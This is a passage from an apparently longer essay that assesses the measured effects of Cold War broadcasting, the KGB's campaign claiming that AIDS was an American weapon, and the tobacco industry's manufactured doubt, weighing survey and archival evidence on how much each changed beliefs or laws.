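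Within two years of the uprising, Holt (1958), in *Radio Free Europe*, was analysing the accusation that the station had encouraged it. The charge is difficult to settle because Hungarians had many other reasons to revolt. Poland also had a crisis in 1956 and a Radio Free Europe service, yet it avoided a war, and Polish communist leaders later credited the station with not making matters worse. The broadcasts alone therefore can't explain what happened in Budapest. But if Rév is right, they helped to create a false hope that the station's rules were meant to prevent, and listeners drew that hope from the clear signal as much as from what the broadcasters said.

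The Hungarian revolt also alarmed the Kremlin, which intensified repression at home in 1957 and 1958. Bulgaria's security service blamed Radio Free Europe for the revolt and began to watch the station closely. When Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the station's staff studied the mistakes of 1956 to avoid contributing to violence again.

### West German television in East Germany

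Listeners to Western radio thought differently from other Soviet citizens. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Parta's unit found that 22 percent of listeners approved of the Soviet action, compared with 70 percent of non-listeners. But people who already distrusted the government were more likely to tune in. In the Hoover Institution's *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR*, Parta accepts that such correlations do not prove causation, and that before the reforms of the late 1980s the broadcasts may have done little more than reinforce the views of the one in eight urban adults who were already highly critical of the system.

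A natural experiment in East Germany comes closer to separating the effect of Western broadcasts from people's decision to tune in. West German television reached most of the country, but terrain and distance cut off most of the Dresden district in the south-east. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from Dresden and seven districts with reception. An East German youth research institute ran the survey between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn, which gave them some reason to answer honestly.

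In Dresden 64 percent of people never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the districts with reception. To estimate the effect of watching, Kern and Hainmueller divided the difference in average support for the regime by the difference in the share who watched, as in the first part of the persuasion rate. For example, if average support was 0.10 of a point higher in the districts with reception and the share who watched was 0.66 higher, the effect would be about 0.15 of a point. The estimate applies to the roughly 62 percent of the sample who would watch if they had reception but not if they lived in Dresden.

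This comparison works only if Dresden would otherwise have resembled the other districts. It did not stand out as very different on 24 measures, including housing, doctors, pollution and crime. In the fairly free elections of 1946, before West German television existed, the communist-led party won close to its average share of the vote there. East Germans also moved house so rarely that few could have left Dresden for better television.

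Kern and Hainmueller used the reception gap to estimate the effect of watching West German television, and found that it raised support for the East German regime. They measured support by whether respondents believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany, and thought that the state used its power in line with their own views. After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other characteristics, they found increases of between 0.19 and 0.26 on a four-point scale, which they express as 11 to 15 percent more support. A simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers showed almost no difference, probably because discontented people were keener to watch.

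Western television seems to have made life in East Germany easier to bear, mainly by entertaining people. Watching it raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale. It may also have made West Germany less attractive by showing its crime and unemployment, but that effect was less than half as large and not quite statistically significant.

Exit visa applications showed the same pattern. Applying could lose an East German their job, so applications are a good sign of serious discontent. Within the Dresden district, counties with no reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 residents a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.82 in counties with full or partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, residents illegally put up a satellite dish, and local officials begged the authorities to leave it alone, saying people had become "much more content" and had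 withdrawn all their visa applications. In August 1988 the Politburo lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

Part of the measured effect may be resentment at being left out, because people in Dresden knew that most other East Germans could watch Western television and complained about missing it. If so, support would have been higher in a country where nobody had Western television. An earlier survey and a second town with poor reception gave similar results, but neither rules out this explanation. The study also mostly covers young people, and compares any viewing with none.

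Its result doesn't transfer directly to Radio Free Europe or Radio Liberty either, because West German stations made programmes for West Germans and carried far more entertainment than Radio Liberty. But radio may have had a similar calming effect in a different way. The political scientist Ken Jowitt argues that listening in private let people feel they were resisting without taking any risk, which may have helped regimes survive. He thinks this could explain why so many Romanians listened in a country with almost no organised opposition. More recently, *Information from Abroad* reported a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users. It found that fairly positive foreign coverage of other countries could improve opinions of China among readers who chose it.

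### Radio Liberty and the 1991 election

At least one study of Radio Liberty suggests the opposite. Shortwave signals travel long distances by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere whose condition varies from place to place. In his 2016 doctoral thesis, *Essays on political economy*, Garcia-Arenas used this variation to estimate how well each Russian electoral district could receive the station. He then compared how districts with better and worse reception voted in the 1991 presidential election, Russia's first democratic one.

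Better reception increased the vote for Boris Yeltsin, and Garcia-Arenas reports in a seminar summary that it also reduced support for the communists. Survey evidence and placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, supported the result. The design has an advantage over Parta's correlations because reception varied with the state of the ionosphere, which voters could not control. But a statistically significant effect may still be small, and districts with better reception could have differed in other ways that affected voting.

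The result is limited evidence about covert sponsorship because by 1991 Radio Liberty's American funding had been public for almost twenty years and the Soviet Union no longer jammed the station. Voters also had a real choice to make within a few months, as Russian viewers of NTV did in 1999. The East Germans in the survey had no such choice and watched mostly for entertainment. These differences could explain why Western broadcasting helped an opposition candidate in 1991 but helped the communist regime in East Germany.

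### The claim that broadcasting won the Cold War

Admirers of the stations make much larger claims. In 1989 the director of an institute in Kiev wrote to Radio Liberty that the changes in the Soviet Union were "in great part" due to Western radio. Johnson and Parta are more careful but still call the broadcasts' impact remarkable. But the rival explanations are strong. The Soviet bloc's economies could not match Western living standards, its ruling parties were corrupt, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, started reforms he could not control. Jowitt considers the corruption and the reforms decisive. Oldřich Tůma, a Czech historian, says foreign radio never started a crisis in Czechoslovakia or decisively changed the regime's policies.

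The audience figures give little support to the idea that Western radio determined when the collapse came. Listening in the Soviet Union was fairly stable in the early 1980s and fell just as Gorbachev's reforms were starting. It recovered only after political debate had opened up and jamming had stopped.

Comparing countries also suggests that a communist regime could fall without heavy listening to Radio Free Europe. In Poland, 40 to 50 percent of adults regularly listened to the station for most of the period. Czechoslovakia jammed it effectively until early 1989, and in Bulgaria it had little influence on events until the late 1980s. Yet communist rule broke down in all three within about a year. Radio could still have played a large role, because Poland went first and its example may have spread to countries where fewer people had listened.

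The broadcasts gave people facts that their governments withheld. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, 36 percent of Soviet citizens in one survey first heard about it from Western radio, compared with 28 percent from Soviet television. In Czechoslovakia, where state media gave no health instructions, nearly half of those polled took precautions such as eating fewer vegetables, and Tůma credits Western stations with the advice. Soviet media also became faster and more attractive, partly to compete with them. In 1964 the Soviet Union founded Mayak, a station that mixed news and music on the Western model.

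Radio may also have influenced the people who ran these countries. In the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Freedom Over the Airwaves* (2015), a visitor recalls that a member of Poland's Central Committee confided in 1971 that all his colleagues listened to Radio Free Europe every day. Polish leaders received daily transcripts, and in the 1980s they sometimes made decisions just to prove the station's predictions wrong. Opponents inside the party exploited this by leaking plans they wanted to stop.

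Oleg Kalugin, a former head of Soviet foreign counterintelligence, thinks that apart from its entertainment, Radio Liberty had no significant influence on ordinary listeners. He believes it influenced the political elite most, and that years of broadcasts and transcripts convinced party members that the Soviet Union needed fundamental change. If he is right, radio and Gorbachev's reforms are not wholly separate explanations, because radio helped prepare the officials who supported the reforms. But Kalugin's evidence is his own experience, and those officials also saw the economy's failures every day. Historians could test his claim by comparing the later careers and votes of officials who received the transcripts with those of similar officials who didn't.

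## The Soviet story that AIDS was an American weapon

While Western stations broadcast to the Soviet bloc, Soviet intelligence officers ran their own covert campaigns for political influence, which they called active measures. They used forgeries, planted stories and front organizations. One of the best documented campaigns spread the claim that American military scientists created HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. The campaign lasted only about five years, but people were still repeating the story decades later.

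The historian Thomas Boghardt (*Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, 2009) describes how the KGB, the Soviet security service, usually planted a story. Officers posted abroad read the local press and suggested ideas, most of which headquarters rejected. Specialists wrote up the ideas it accepted in Russian and had them translated. The KGB then tried to get the story into a newspaper outside the Soviet bloc, so that Soviet media could quote it as foreign news.

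### From an Indian newspaper to 80 countries

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, a left-wing New Delhi newspaper that the KGB had reportedly helped to found, printed an anonymous letter from a supposed American scientist. The writer claimed that the Pentagon had developed AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and would soon move its experiments to Pakistan. Much of the rest of the letter was true. The United States had developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick until President Nixon banned the work in 1969. Boghardt thinks the KGB wrote the letter, partly because it cites an obscure US Army magazine and contains odd English such as "virus flu".

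No other newspaper picked up the letter. Few Indians were worried about AIDS in 1983, and Soviet media did not repeat the claim. By 1985 the disease was a global concern, and the US government had just accused the Soviet Union of producing biological weapons. That September the KGB sent a telegram asking Bulgarian intelligence to help spread the idea that AIDS came from American weapons experiments that had got out of control. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, who published the telegram in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*, call it the first archival evidence of the campaign. On 30 October the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published a long article on the subject, citing the *Patriot*.

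Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, made the story sound scientific. In a 47-page pamphlet from 1986, he, his wife Lilli and a colleague argued that researchers at Fort Detrick had made HIV by combining a sheep virus with a human one. They claimed that the researchers tested it on prisoners, and that the army released the men because they still seemed healthy, as AIDS takes years to develop. The men then supposedly carried the virus to New York. In fact, HIV descends from viruses of African apes and monkeys, and its most widespread form probably passed from chimpanzees to people in Cameroon around 1908.

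In September 1986, a brochure setting out Segal's theory circulated in Zimbabwe at a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly poorer countries. Many African leaders and journalists welcomed the theory because they thought Western scientists were blaming Africa for the disease. Newspapers in 25 African countries reported Segal's claims, and London's *Sunday Express* interviewed him in October. By late 1987 the story had appeared in more than 200 periodicals in 80 countries. Soviet propagandists adapted it to local audiences. They told Turks that American bases were breeding grounds for AIDS, and in Africa they combined the story with an older rumour about an American weapon designed to kill black people.

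American officials' early attempts to rebut the story were clumsy. A State Department spokesman said the *Patriot* had never printed such a letter, but his colleagues had searched only as far back as 1984, and the letter was older. *Literaturnaya Gazeta* responded by reproducing it.

The Soviet government backed down once the campaign began to hurt Soviet interests. AIDS was spreading in the Soviet Union, and Moscow wanted to exchange research with American scientists, who resented the accusation. In October 1987 the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, complained to Mikhail Gorbachev that the Soviet Union was peddling "bum dope" about AIDS. Soon afterwards the Soviet Academy of Sciences disowned the story in the government newspaper *Izvestia*. Another Soviet newspaper defended it the same day, but Soviet-bloc media had largely dropped it by the summer of 1988. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov,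 the head of Russian foreign intelligence, admitted the KGB's involvement.

### The dispute over East Germany's part

Historians agree that the KGB promoted the story, but not on how much the East German security service, the Stasi, contributed. Boghardt gives the Stasi a leading role. He thinks its contacts probably steered Segal towards the subject without telling him why, and that it supplied much of the material for his pamphlet. In October 1986 two men claiming to be American diplomats visited Segal and asked about his theory. Boghardt concludes that they were Stasi officers who hoped Segal would think they were from the CIA and become more confident in his theory. Boghardt's account relies heavily on Günter Bohnsack, a retired officer from the Stasi's disinformation department.

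Geissler and Sprinkle, in *Disinformation squared* (2013), checked these claims against Stasi files, the Segals' papers and witnesses' memories. They found that the visitors really were American diplomats. A Stasi report had named them, and one of them confirmed the visit in 2013. They also found that Stefan Heym, a famous East German novelist, arranged his interview with Segal himself after hearing about the theory from his doctor. Boghardt calls the interview a major coup for the Stasi, but the Stasi, which was spying on Heym, found out about it weeks later. Four West German weeklies turned the interview down before a Berlin daily printed it.

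Selvage and Nehring credit the Stasi with a larger role. Its officers registered an operation called "Denver" in July 1986 and promised the Bulgarians a scientific study, which was clearly Segal's. They listed one or both of the Segals as contacts, gave Jakob at least one piece of advice, and hinted that they had helped to photocopy and distribute the brochure. But Selvage and Nehring leave open whether the Stasi influenced Jakob's research, because about 90 percent of the files of its foreign intelligence branch have disappeared.

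In reply, *Were our critics right about the Stasi?* (Geissler and Sprinkle, 2019) calls the Stasi's efforts "late, limited, inept, and inconsequential". Two years earlier a German appeal court had found Geissler and Sprinkle's analysis persuasive, though the case was only about whether the Stasi had helped to pay for a documentary. Geissler also has a personal history with Segal's theory. As an East German scientist he publicly called it nonsense in 1989, and Segal complained about him to the party leadership.

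The surviving documents support Geissler and Sprinkle's account of the diplomats and Heym over Boghardt's, which depends on an old officer's memory. They also show that some Stasi officers wanted to help, but not that they achieved much. If Segal was acting on his own, as seems likely, the story's most effective advocate was a volunteer, and some of its spread might have happened without the KGB or the Stasi.

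### Press clippings as proof of success

In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that their joint efforts had helped spread the story widely. The story had spread widely, but the KGB offered no evidence about whether readers believed it. Press clippings lent themselves to the exaggeration that the historian Thomas Rid found among Cold War operators, because an officer could collect them easily and his superiors had little way to check whether anyone had been persuaded.

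The Stasi's reports were less reliable still. In 1989 its officers told the Bulgarians that the West German magazine *Stern* had covered the AIDS story, without mentioning that *Stern* had harshly criticized Segal's theory. They also claimed to have put 40,000 marks into a West German documentary about the origin of AIDS, which the filmmakers deny. If the Stasi did pay, it got little for its money. Geissler and Sprinkle found that less than 5 of the film's 43 minutes dealt with the theory, and that of the 13 people who gave their opinions, only the Segals believed it.

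Some of these boasts were later repeated as fact in histories. Boghardt writes that East German leaders were delighted to see Segal's claims in the final report of the Zimbabwe summit, but Geissler and Sprinkle say the report did not contain them. American officials also judged the campaign by its press coverage, and one said that if media replay was a sign of success, the campaign had been very successful.

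### Belief in the United States and South Africa

In a 1992 survey, Boghardt reports, 15 percent of a random sample of Americans thought it definitely or probably true that the AIDS virus was created deliberately in a government laboratory. Belief was more common among African Americans. In a 2005 study, nearly half of them thought AIDS was man-made, more than a quarter thought it came from a government laboratory, and 12 percent thought the CIA had created and spread it.

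*Health conspiracy theories*, a 2025 review, summarises surveys of 1,133 adults in four American cities in 1999–2000 and 1,162 adults in three cities in 2003. Belief in a conspiracy about the origin of AIDS rose from 27.8 to 34.1 percent among Black respondents and fell from 23.6 to 21.9 percent among Hispanic respondents. The trends are uncertain because the set of cities changed between surveys, but belief was still common fifteen years after the Soviet media dropped the story.

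The economist Nicoli Nattrass used a survey of 2,901 young adults in Cape Town, South Africa, for her book *The AIDS Conspiracy*. According to a review by Mbali (2013), 23 percent of the African men and 10 percent of the African women agreed that "AIDS was created by scientists in America". Across a set of questions about AIDS conspiracies, 16 percent of Africans agreed on average, compared with 1 percent of everyone else.

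A survey in Soweto found much less belief. For *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto*, Hogg and colleagues (2017) questioned 830 people aged 14 to 19 between 2010 and 2012. Only 8.6 percent held any conspiracy belief about where HIV came from, and 2.3 percent, or 19 people, named the US government. Another 45 percent were unsure. The respondents were younger than those in Cape Town, but the wording probably matters too. The Cape Town survey asked people whether they agreed with a statement about American scientists, and people often agree with ideas they would not have come up with themselves. Hogg and colleagues instead asked where HIV came from.

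### How much of the belief came from Moscow

Estimating Moscow's share of the belief again requires knowing how many people would have held it without the campaign. If, for example, 30 percent of a group thought the government made AIDS, and 24 percent would have thought so anyway, Moscow's share would be 6 points, or a fifth of the believers. Nobody knows the second figure. None of these surveys compared people who had encountered the Soviet story with similar people who had not.

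Quite a few people would probably have believed the story without the Soviet campaign, because similar suspicions arose independently. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), Selvage says some gay Americans were already accusing their government in 1983 of making the virus. In January 1985, months before the KGB revived its campaign, a Green member of the West German parliament suggested that AIDS might have come from a laboratory accident. Around the same time, some West Berliners were saying that the CIA had created it to kill gay men. Soviet propagandists copied some of their material from a gay magazine in New York, and American conspiracy theorists in turn cited texts linked to the KGB. By then it would have been hard to tell where a particular version had started.

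Black Americans also had good reasons to distrust their government. From 1932 to 1972, in the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis without effective treatment so it could observe the disease, even after penicillin had been shown to work. One researcher argues in aidsmap's *African American people's AIDS conspiracy beliefs* that these rumours come from distrust combined with social anxiety, rather than from ignorance. If so, a Soviet newspaper article could at most have given that distrust a new target.

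South Africans had a similar history. *Investing in the future*, a study of HIV research there, mentions reports that government laboratories tried to spread HIV through infected sex workers in the last days of apartheid. In *An Interview with Nicoli Nattrass* (Columbia University Press), Nattrass says a common local story blames AIDS on the apartheid government's weapons programme, working with American help. But in *Understanding the origins and prevalence of AIDS conspiracy beliefs*, Nattrass (2012) thinks this history only partly explains such beliefs, and that political leaders who promoted them deserve criticism.

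The gap between 16 percent and 1 percent in Cape Town supports the historical explanation. Both groups lived in the same city, so the Soviet story is unlikely to have reached one of them sixteen times as often. Their different experiences of the South African state are a more plausible cause. But the campaign may still have mattered, because a grievance can make people receptive to a story but the details have to come from somewhere else.

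Selvage and Nehring argue that the KGB made Fort Detrick famous as the place where AIDS was supposedly created, so anyone who names it is probably repeating the Soviet version, at least indirectly. To help trace the KGB's influence, researchers could ask people who believe the story where the virus was made and count how many say Fort Detrick. The count would miss people who had forgotten the name. It would also include people who would have believed some other version anyway, so it would measure how far the Soviet version spread better than how much Moscow changed what people believed.

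On present evidence, nobody can calculate how much Moscow contributed to belief in the story. The KGB was probably responsible for the Fort Detrick version and for much of its spread through the African and Asian press in 1986 and 1987, but there is no good reason to credit it with most of the belief among Black Americans. In the Soweto sample, it could have persuaded at most the 19 teenagers who blamed the US government, or 2.3 percent.

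It is also hard to tell how much harm the story caused. President Thabo Mbeki's government delayed HIV drugs in South Africa, and one study that Mbali cites estimated that providing them between 2000 and 2005 could have averted 333,000 deaths. Selvage says that Mbeki came to believe the Fort Detrick theory, among others. But Mbeki's policy drew mainly on Western dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS and thought the drugs were poisonous. Their view contradicts the Soviet story, in which HIV is deadly enough to be a weapon. Evidence on individual behaviour is also mixed. Several studies link AIDS conspiracy beliefs to riskier sex and to not taking treatment, but in one American study of 226 older adults, believers were more likely to get tested.

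### A rumour that spread without its sponsor

The story's persistence suggests that a rumour takes little effort to sustain if it fits an existing grievance. The *Patriot* letter failed in 1983, when its readers had little reason to care about AIDS. In 1991, after the Soviet campaign had ended, someone wrote to a Zimbabwean newspaper claiming that the CIA had exported condoms contaminated with AIDS. People who feared the disease and distrusted the United States kept the story going and changed it to suit new events.

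A sponsor saves money by relying on other people to spread a rumour, but it can't control what they say, and they may turn the story against it. Lyndon LaRouche, a far-right American politician, promoted a version in which Soviet infiltrators had engineered the virus at Fort Detrick.

### Bezmenov's plan to demoralise the West

Yuri Bezmenov believed the Soviet Union was attempting something far more ambitious. He had worked in India for Novosti, a Soviet press agency that cooperated closely with the KGB, before defecting in 1970. In a 1984 interview with the American writer G. Edward Griffin, he said that the KGB spent only about 15 percent of its time, money and manpower on spying, and the other 85 percent on slowly changing how people in other countries saw the world.

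Bezmenov described four stages. The first, demoralisation, took 15 to 20 years, the time it took to educate one generation, and left people unable to recognise the truth even when shown proof. The enemy's economy and defences then became unstable over two to five years, a crisis followed within weeks, and a new regime took over. He thought the first stage was already complete in the United States, and that Americans had done most of the work themselves.

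Parts of this fit the record. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent at least $3 billion a year on active measures. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly copied files and defected in 1992, reported that the KGB planted 5,510 stories in the Indian press in 1975 alone and controlled ten newspapers in India, the country Bezmenov knew best. Mitrokhin's notes also describe attempts to inflame racial conflict in the United States.

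But the KGB expected its foreign intelligence officers to spend 25 percent of their time on active measures, not 85 percent. Its largest campaigns needed approval from the Soviet leadership and were usually meant to last several years, rather than a generation. The AIDS campaign had a narrow aim, and its timing depended on events. The KGB set the story aside for two years, revived it when the disease became frightening, and cut it back when it interfered with medical research.

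Researchers have found no plan to demoralise the West over a generation through its schools and culture in Mitrokhin's published notes, or in the Bulgarian and East German files on the AIDS campaign. This is not conclusive, because the KGB's own foreign intelligence archive has never been open to researchers. Still, a programme that took up most of the KGB's resources for decades would probably have left clear traces in what Mitrokhin copied.

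Even a written plan would not show that the plan had worked. Bezmenov pointed to radical ideas in American universities and the weakening of traditional morals, but the Vietnam War, the civil rights movement and the growth of higher education could explain much of this without Soviet involvement. He also held that Americans had mostly demoralised themselves, so under his theory American society would look much the same whether the KGB had succeeded or done nothing. Mitrokhin's figures can't settle the matter either, because the count of 5,510 planted stories measures only how much the KGB produced.

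## The tobacco industry's campaign to keep smoking's harms in doubt

American lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to release millions of internal papers, which anyone can read, unlike the KGB's archive. This makes the companies' slow covert campaign the best documented one. From 1953 until the late 1990s, they tried to persuade the public that scientists had not settled whether smoking causes disease. Historians call the result manufactured doubt, meaning doubt that a sponsor creates on purpose to delay a change it fears.

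Even this archive is incomplete. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that in 2004 a judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $2.75 million as a penalty because eleven of its executives and officers had broken an order to preserve documents. The surviving papers are enough to establish what the companies wanted and how they pursued it, but it is much harder to tell how far the companies slowed the public's acceptance of the danger or the laws that followed.

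### How the companies created doubt

By late 1953 at least five epidemiological studies had examined the link between smoking and lung cancer. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met John W. Hill of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that funding science would be better than shunning it. *Fake News*, drawing on a history by Allan Brandt, describes his plan for a new industry body that would appear to sponsor research into smoking. In practice it would promote scientists who doubted the link, or pay for work on the basic causes of cancer, which drew effort away from studying cigarettes. Its spokesmen would say that every story has two sides and call for more research, implying that the existing studies were inadequate.

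On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in 448 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, and promised impartial research into smoking and health. The companies sponsored the committee openly but hid its purpose. *TIRC Announced*, an archive copy of the advertisement, describes the committee as a group of 14 named companies and trade associations. When the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, a press release said that independent doctors and scientists would set its research policy. A federal court later found that the companies controlled that policy.

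Other parts of the campaign hid their sponsor too. According to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*, by the 1970s the industry was secretly funding social scientists to start controversies about the benefits of smoking and to question its costs. The academic J. J. Boddewyn put his name to reports on tobacco advertising bans that the International Advertising Association published in 1983 and 1986. The reports did not disclose his ties to the industry, according to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*. A Philip Morris memo requested $6,000 for him to write a report that would, among other things, rebut claims that Marlboro's marketing was aimed at children. He also agreed to testify to a parliamentary committee for New Zealand's tobacco institute, for $10,000 plus travel. He admitted in a 1989 journal article that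 he was biased, because he had been a paid expert witness for the industry.

The appeal to fairness worked well on journalists, who already tended to quote both sides. In July 1954 *U.S. News & World Report* gave 14 pages to the question of whether smoking shortens life. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?*, most of the space went to the American Cancer Society and its findings, but the magazine also printed a comment from Clarence Cook Little, the industry committee's scientific director. That December a member of Little's advisory board told the *Washington Post* that he did not believe smoking had anything to do with lung cancer. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* records that newspapers called the board member a "famous lung cancer specialist" and one headline read "Experts Advise—Smoke All You Want".

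Some insiders described the strategy bluntly. A 1969 memo at Brown & Williamson, another of the companies, contained the phrase "doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer, a publicist at the industry's lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, wrote to its president about the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years. SourceWatch, a wiki on public relations, quotes him describing a "holding strategy" that created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it". In public the industry often went further. A 1961 Tobacco Institute press release claimed that recent research had weakened the case against smoking.

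### What Americans believed, and when

Gallup began asking Americans in 1954 whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the answers. The smoking rates below are also Gallup's. Most come from Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, and the 1954 figure comes from Newser.

| Year | Believed smoking causes lung cancer | Smoked in the past week | Medical evidence and regulation |
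|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 39% | 45% | Cancer society researchers report to the American Medical Association |
| 1957 | 50% | 40–45% | An expert study group calls cigarettes an important health hazard |
| 1964 | 62% | 40–45% | The Surgeon General's report; Congress requires pack warnings a year later |
| 1971 | 71% | 40–45% | Cigarette advertising on radio and television ends |
| 1977 | 81% | falling | Airlines have had non-smoking sections since 1973 |
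| 1990 | 94% | 23–28% | Short domestic flights have been smoke-free since 1988 |

How far the public lagged behind the evidence depends on when doctors reached agreement, which was disputed in court. Brandt testified that the world's medical profession had reached a consensus by the 1950s, according to California Healthline's *Medical Historian Testifies on Doubts About Link Between Smoking, Cancer in 1960s*. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientific proof to 1954. The judge in the case, Kessler (2006), concluded in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that the consensus came only with the Surgeon General's report. Most Americans were several years behind the doctors if Brandt is right, but if Kessler is right, 62 percent of Americans agreed with the doctors within two months of the consensus,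 and some of the earlier doubt was reasonable.

The campaign did not stop Americans from hearing that smoking might cause lung cancer. By June 1954, 90 percent had heard or read this. In 1957, 77 percent knew of a new American Cancer Society report, a level of awareness that George Gallup called "a phenomenal figure in polling annals". Any effect of the campaign must therefore have been on whether people believed what they had heard.

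That gap was already wide when the campaign began. In January 1954, the month of the "Frank Statement", 82 percent had heard the claim and 39 percent believed it. The advertisement was at most a few weeks old, so it can't explain much of the 43-point difference. The Nation's *For the Tobacco Industry’s Backlash Against Lung Cancer Science, You’re Welcome* quotes a similar observation about doctors from the year before, when the surgeon Alton Ochsner complained that many would not admit the link, "probably because they themselves smoke".

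The polls from 1957 to 1963 look more like the result of a campaign. Belief reached 50 percent in the summer of 1957, and the next seven polls ranged from 44 to 55 percent, ending at 53 in July 1963. Each poll had about 1,500 respondents or more, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so some of the movement is noise. But there was no clear upward trend, even though the evidence was accumulating and the Surgeon General had publicly warned about smoking in 1959. About a quarter of Americans had no opinion at both the start and the end of this period.

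Belief then rose 9 points between July 1963, before the Surgeon General's report, and March 1964, after it. This suggests that many people had been waiting for an official verdict. The industry's claim that the question was still open would have encouraged them to wait, but so would the lack of a verdict. The 29 percent who were still unconvinced in 1971 are harder to explain this way, because Brandt and Kessler would both have considered the science settled by then.

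### Testing whether the campaign delayed belief

Addiction, advertising and money all worked in the campaign's favor. Smokers had a reason to disbelieve bad news about a habit they could not easily quit. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* notes that Presidents Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Johnson all smoked, and that cigarette companies advertised heavily on radio and television. Governments collected tax on every pack. To show that manufactured doubt also mattered, researchers would need to study people who faced all these pressures but not the campaign.

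Canada is the obvious comparison. Duch and colleagues estimate that the share of Canadians who believed in the link rose from 38 percent in 1954 to 54 percent in 1963, a rise of 16 points, against 14 in the United States. In 1971 the Canadian figure was 58 percent, 13 points below the American one. If the American campaign had been the main reason belief spread slowly, belief should have risen clearly faster in Canada, and it did not. But the comparison is weak, because Canadians read and watched much the same media, so the campaign reached them too. The 1954 figure is also partly an estimate, since 16 percent of Canadians gave a qualified answer that Duch and colleagues had to divide between yes and no.

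In Britain, too, many people had heard that smoking was dangerous but weren't convinced. A government pilot survey in 1960 found that most people knew smoking was associated with lung cancer. In 1962 a public relations firm told the Ministry of Health's advisers that the first job was still to convince people of the danger, according to *Medicine and the Public*. The Royal College of Physicians published its report on smoking the same year, two years before the American one.

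West Germany's cigarette makers had been fighting health warnings for longer. *Inhaling Democracy* describes how they repeatedly responded to Nazi anti-smoking campaigns and, after the war, persuaded the new government to treat tobacco as an important part of economic policy. The British and American reports caused them some trouble but were not a turning point. This suggests that an industry can protect itself by arguing openly about jobs and trade, with little need for scientists working covertly on its behalf.

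None of these countries shows clearly what would have happened without the campaign, because the industry also organised internationally. The table of contents of Kessler's opinion alone lists seven international industry organisations, including an International Committee on Smoking Issues and an information centre. A better comparison might be possible inside the United States. The "Frank Statement" appeared in 258 cities, and Gallup asked its question again in June 1954. If the original responses survive with their locations, researchers could compare smokers in cities where the advertisement ran with smokers in similar cities where it did not. This would measure only the effect of one advertisement over five months, and would miss any effect of the news coverage, which was nationwide.

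Experiments can at least test whether the method works. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how a panel of economists had divided on various questions. Participants who also read one comment from each side were worse at telling the questions on which the economists largely agreed from those on which they were split, even though they had seen the numbers. Newspaper readers in 1954 had no such numbers, so a quotation from each side could have misled them more. But Koehler measured impressions formed in one sitting, about subjects on which few people have strong feelings. His result makes it plausible that the industry's experts affected what readers thought, but it doesn't show how many readers they affected or for how long.

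### The 2006 judgment and the delay of laws

The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering, and the trial began in September 2004. In a 1,653-page ruling in August 2006, Judge Kessler found that the companies had falsely denied and minimised the harms of smoking for decades, and that before 1964 they had recognised internally that the evidence of harm was growing. According to Public Citizen, her final order covered false statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and secondhand smoke. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009.

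This is far stronger evidence of intent than anything available on the Congress for Cultural Freedom or the KGB. But a fraud case does not require proof that the fraud worked. Kessler found that the companies' false statements had a "natural tendency to influence" people's decisions about whether to start smoking or quit, which leaves open how many people would have quit without those statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she imposed only minor sanctions because an appeals court had restricted what she could order.

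The companies' papers reveal more about laws than about beliefs, because the companies wrote down what they were trying to prevent. In 1966 Brown & Williamson's general counsel proposed that the companies cooperate to resist regulation by Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, partly by attacking studies that linked smoking to disease. A 1989 planning document for a British company, described in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on marketing did not work. The companies promoted these agreements anyway, to head off compulsory rules and gain access to governments.

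A campaign to stop a law only has to influence a few hundred legislators and officials, so it can succeed even if it barely changes public opinion. The American record is mixed. Congress required warning labels in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report. A Harris poll that January, cited by Marist Poll, found that 62 percent of Americans supported them. Cigarette advertising stayed on television and radio until 1971, and most restrictions on smoking in public places came later. The industry surely helped cause some of these delays, since it lobbied hard against regulation and had money and jobs to offer. But nobody has separated the effect of manufactured doubt from that of ordinary lobbying, which legislators could recognize as lobbying.

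### What a year of delay would have cost

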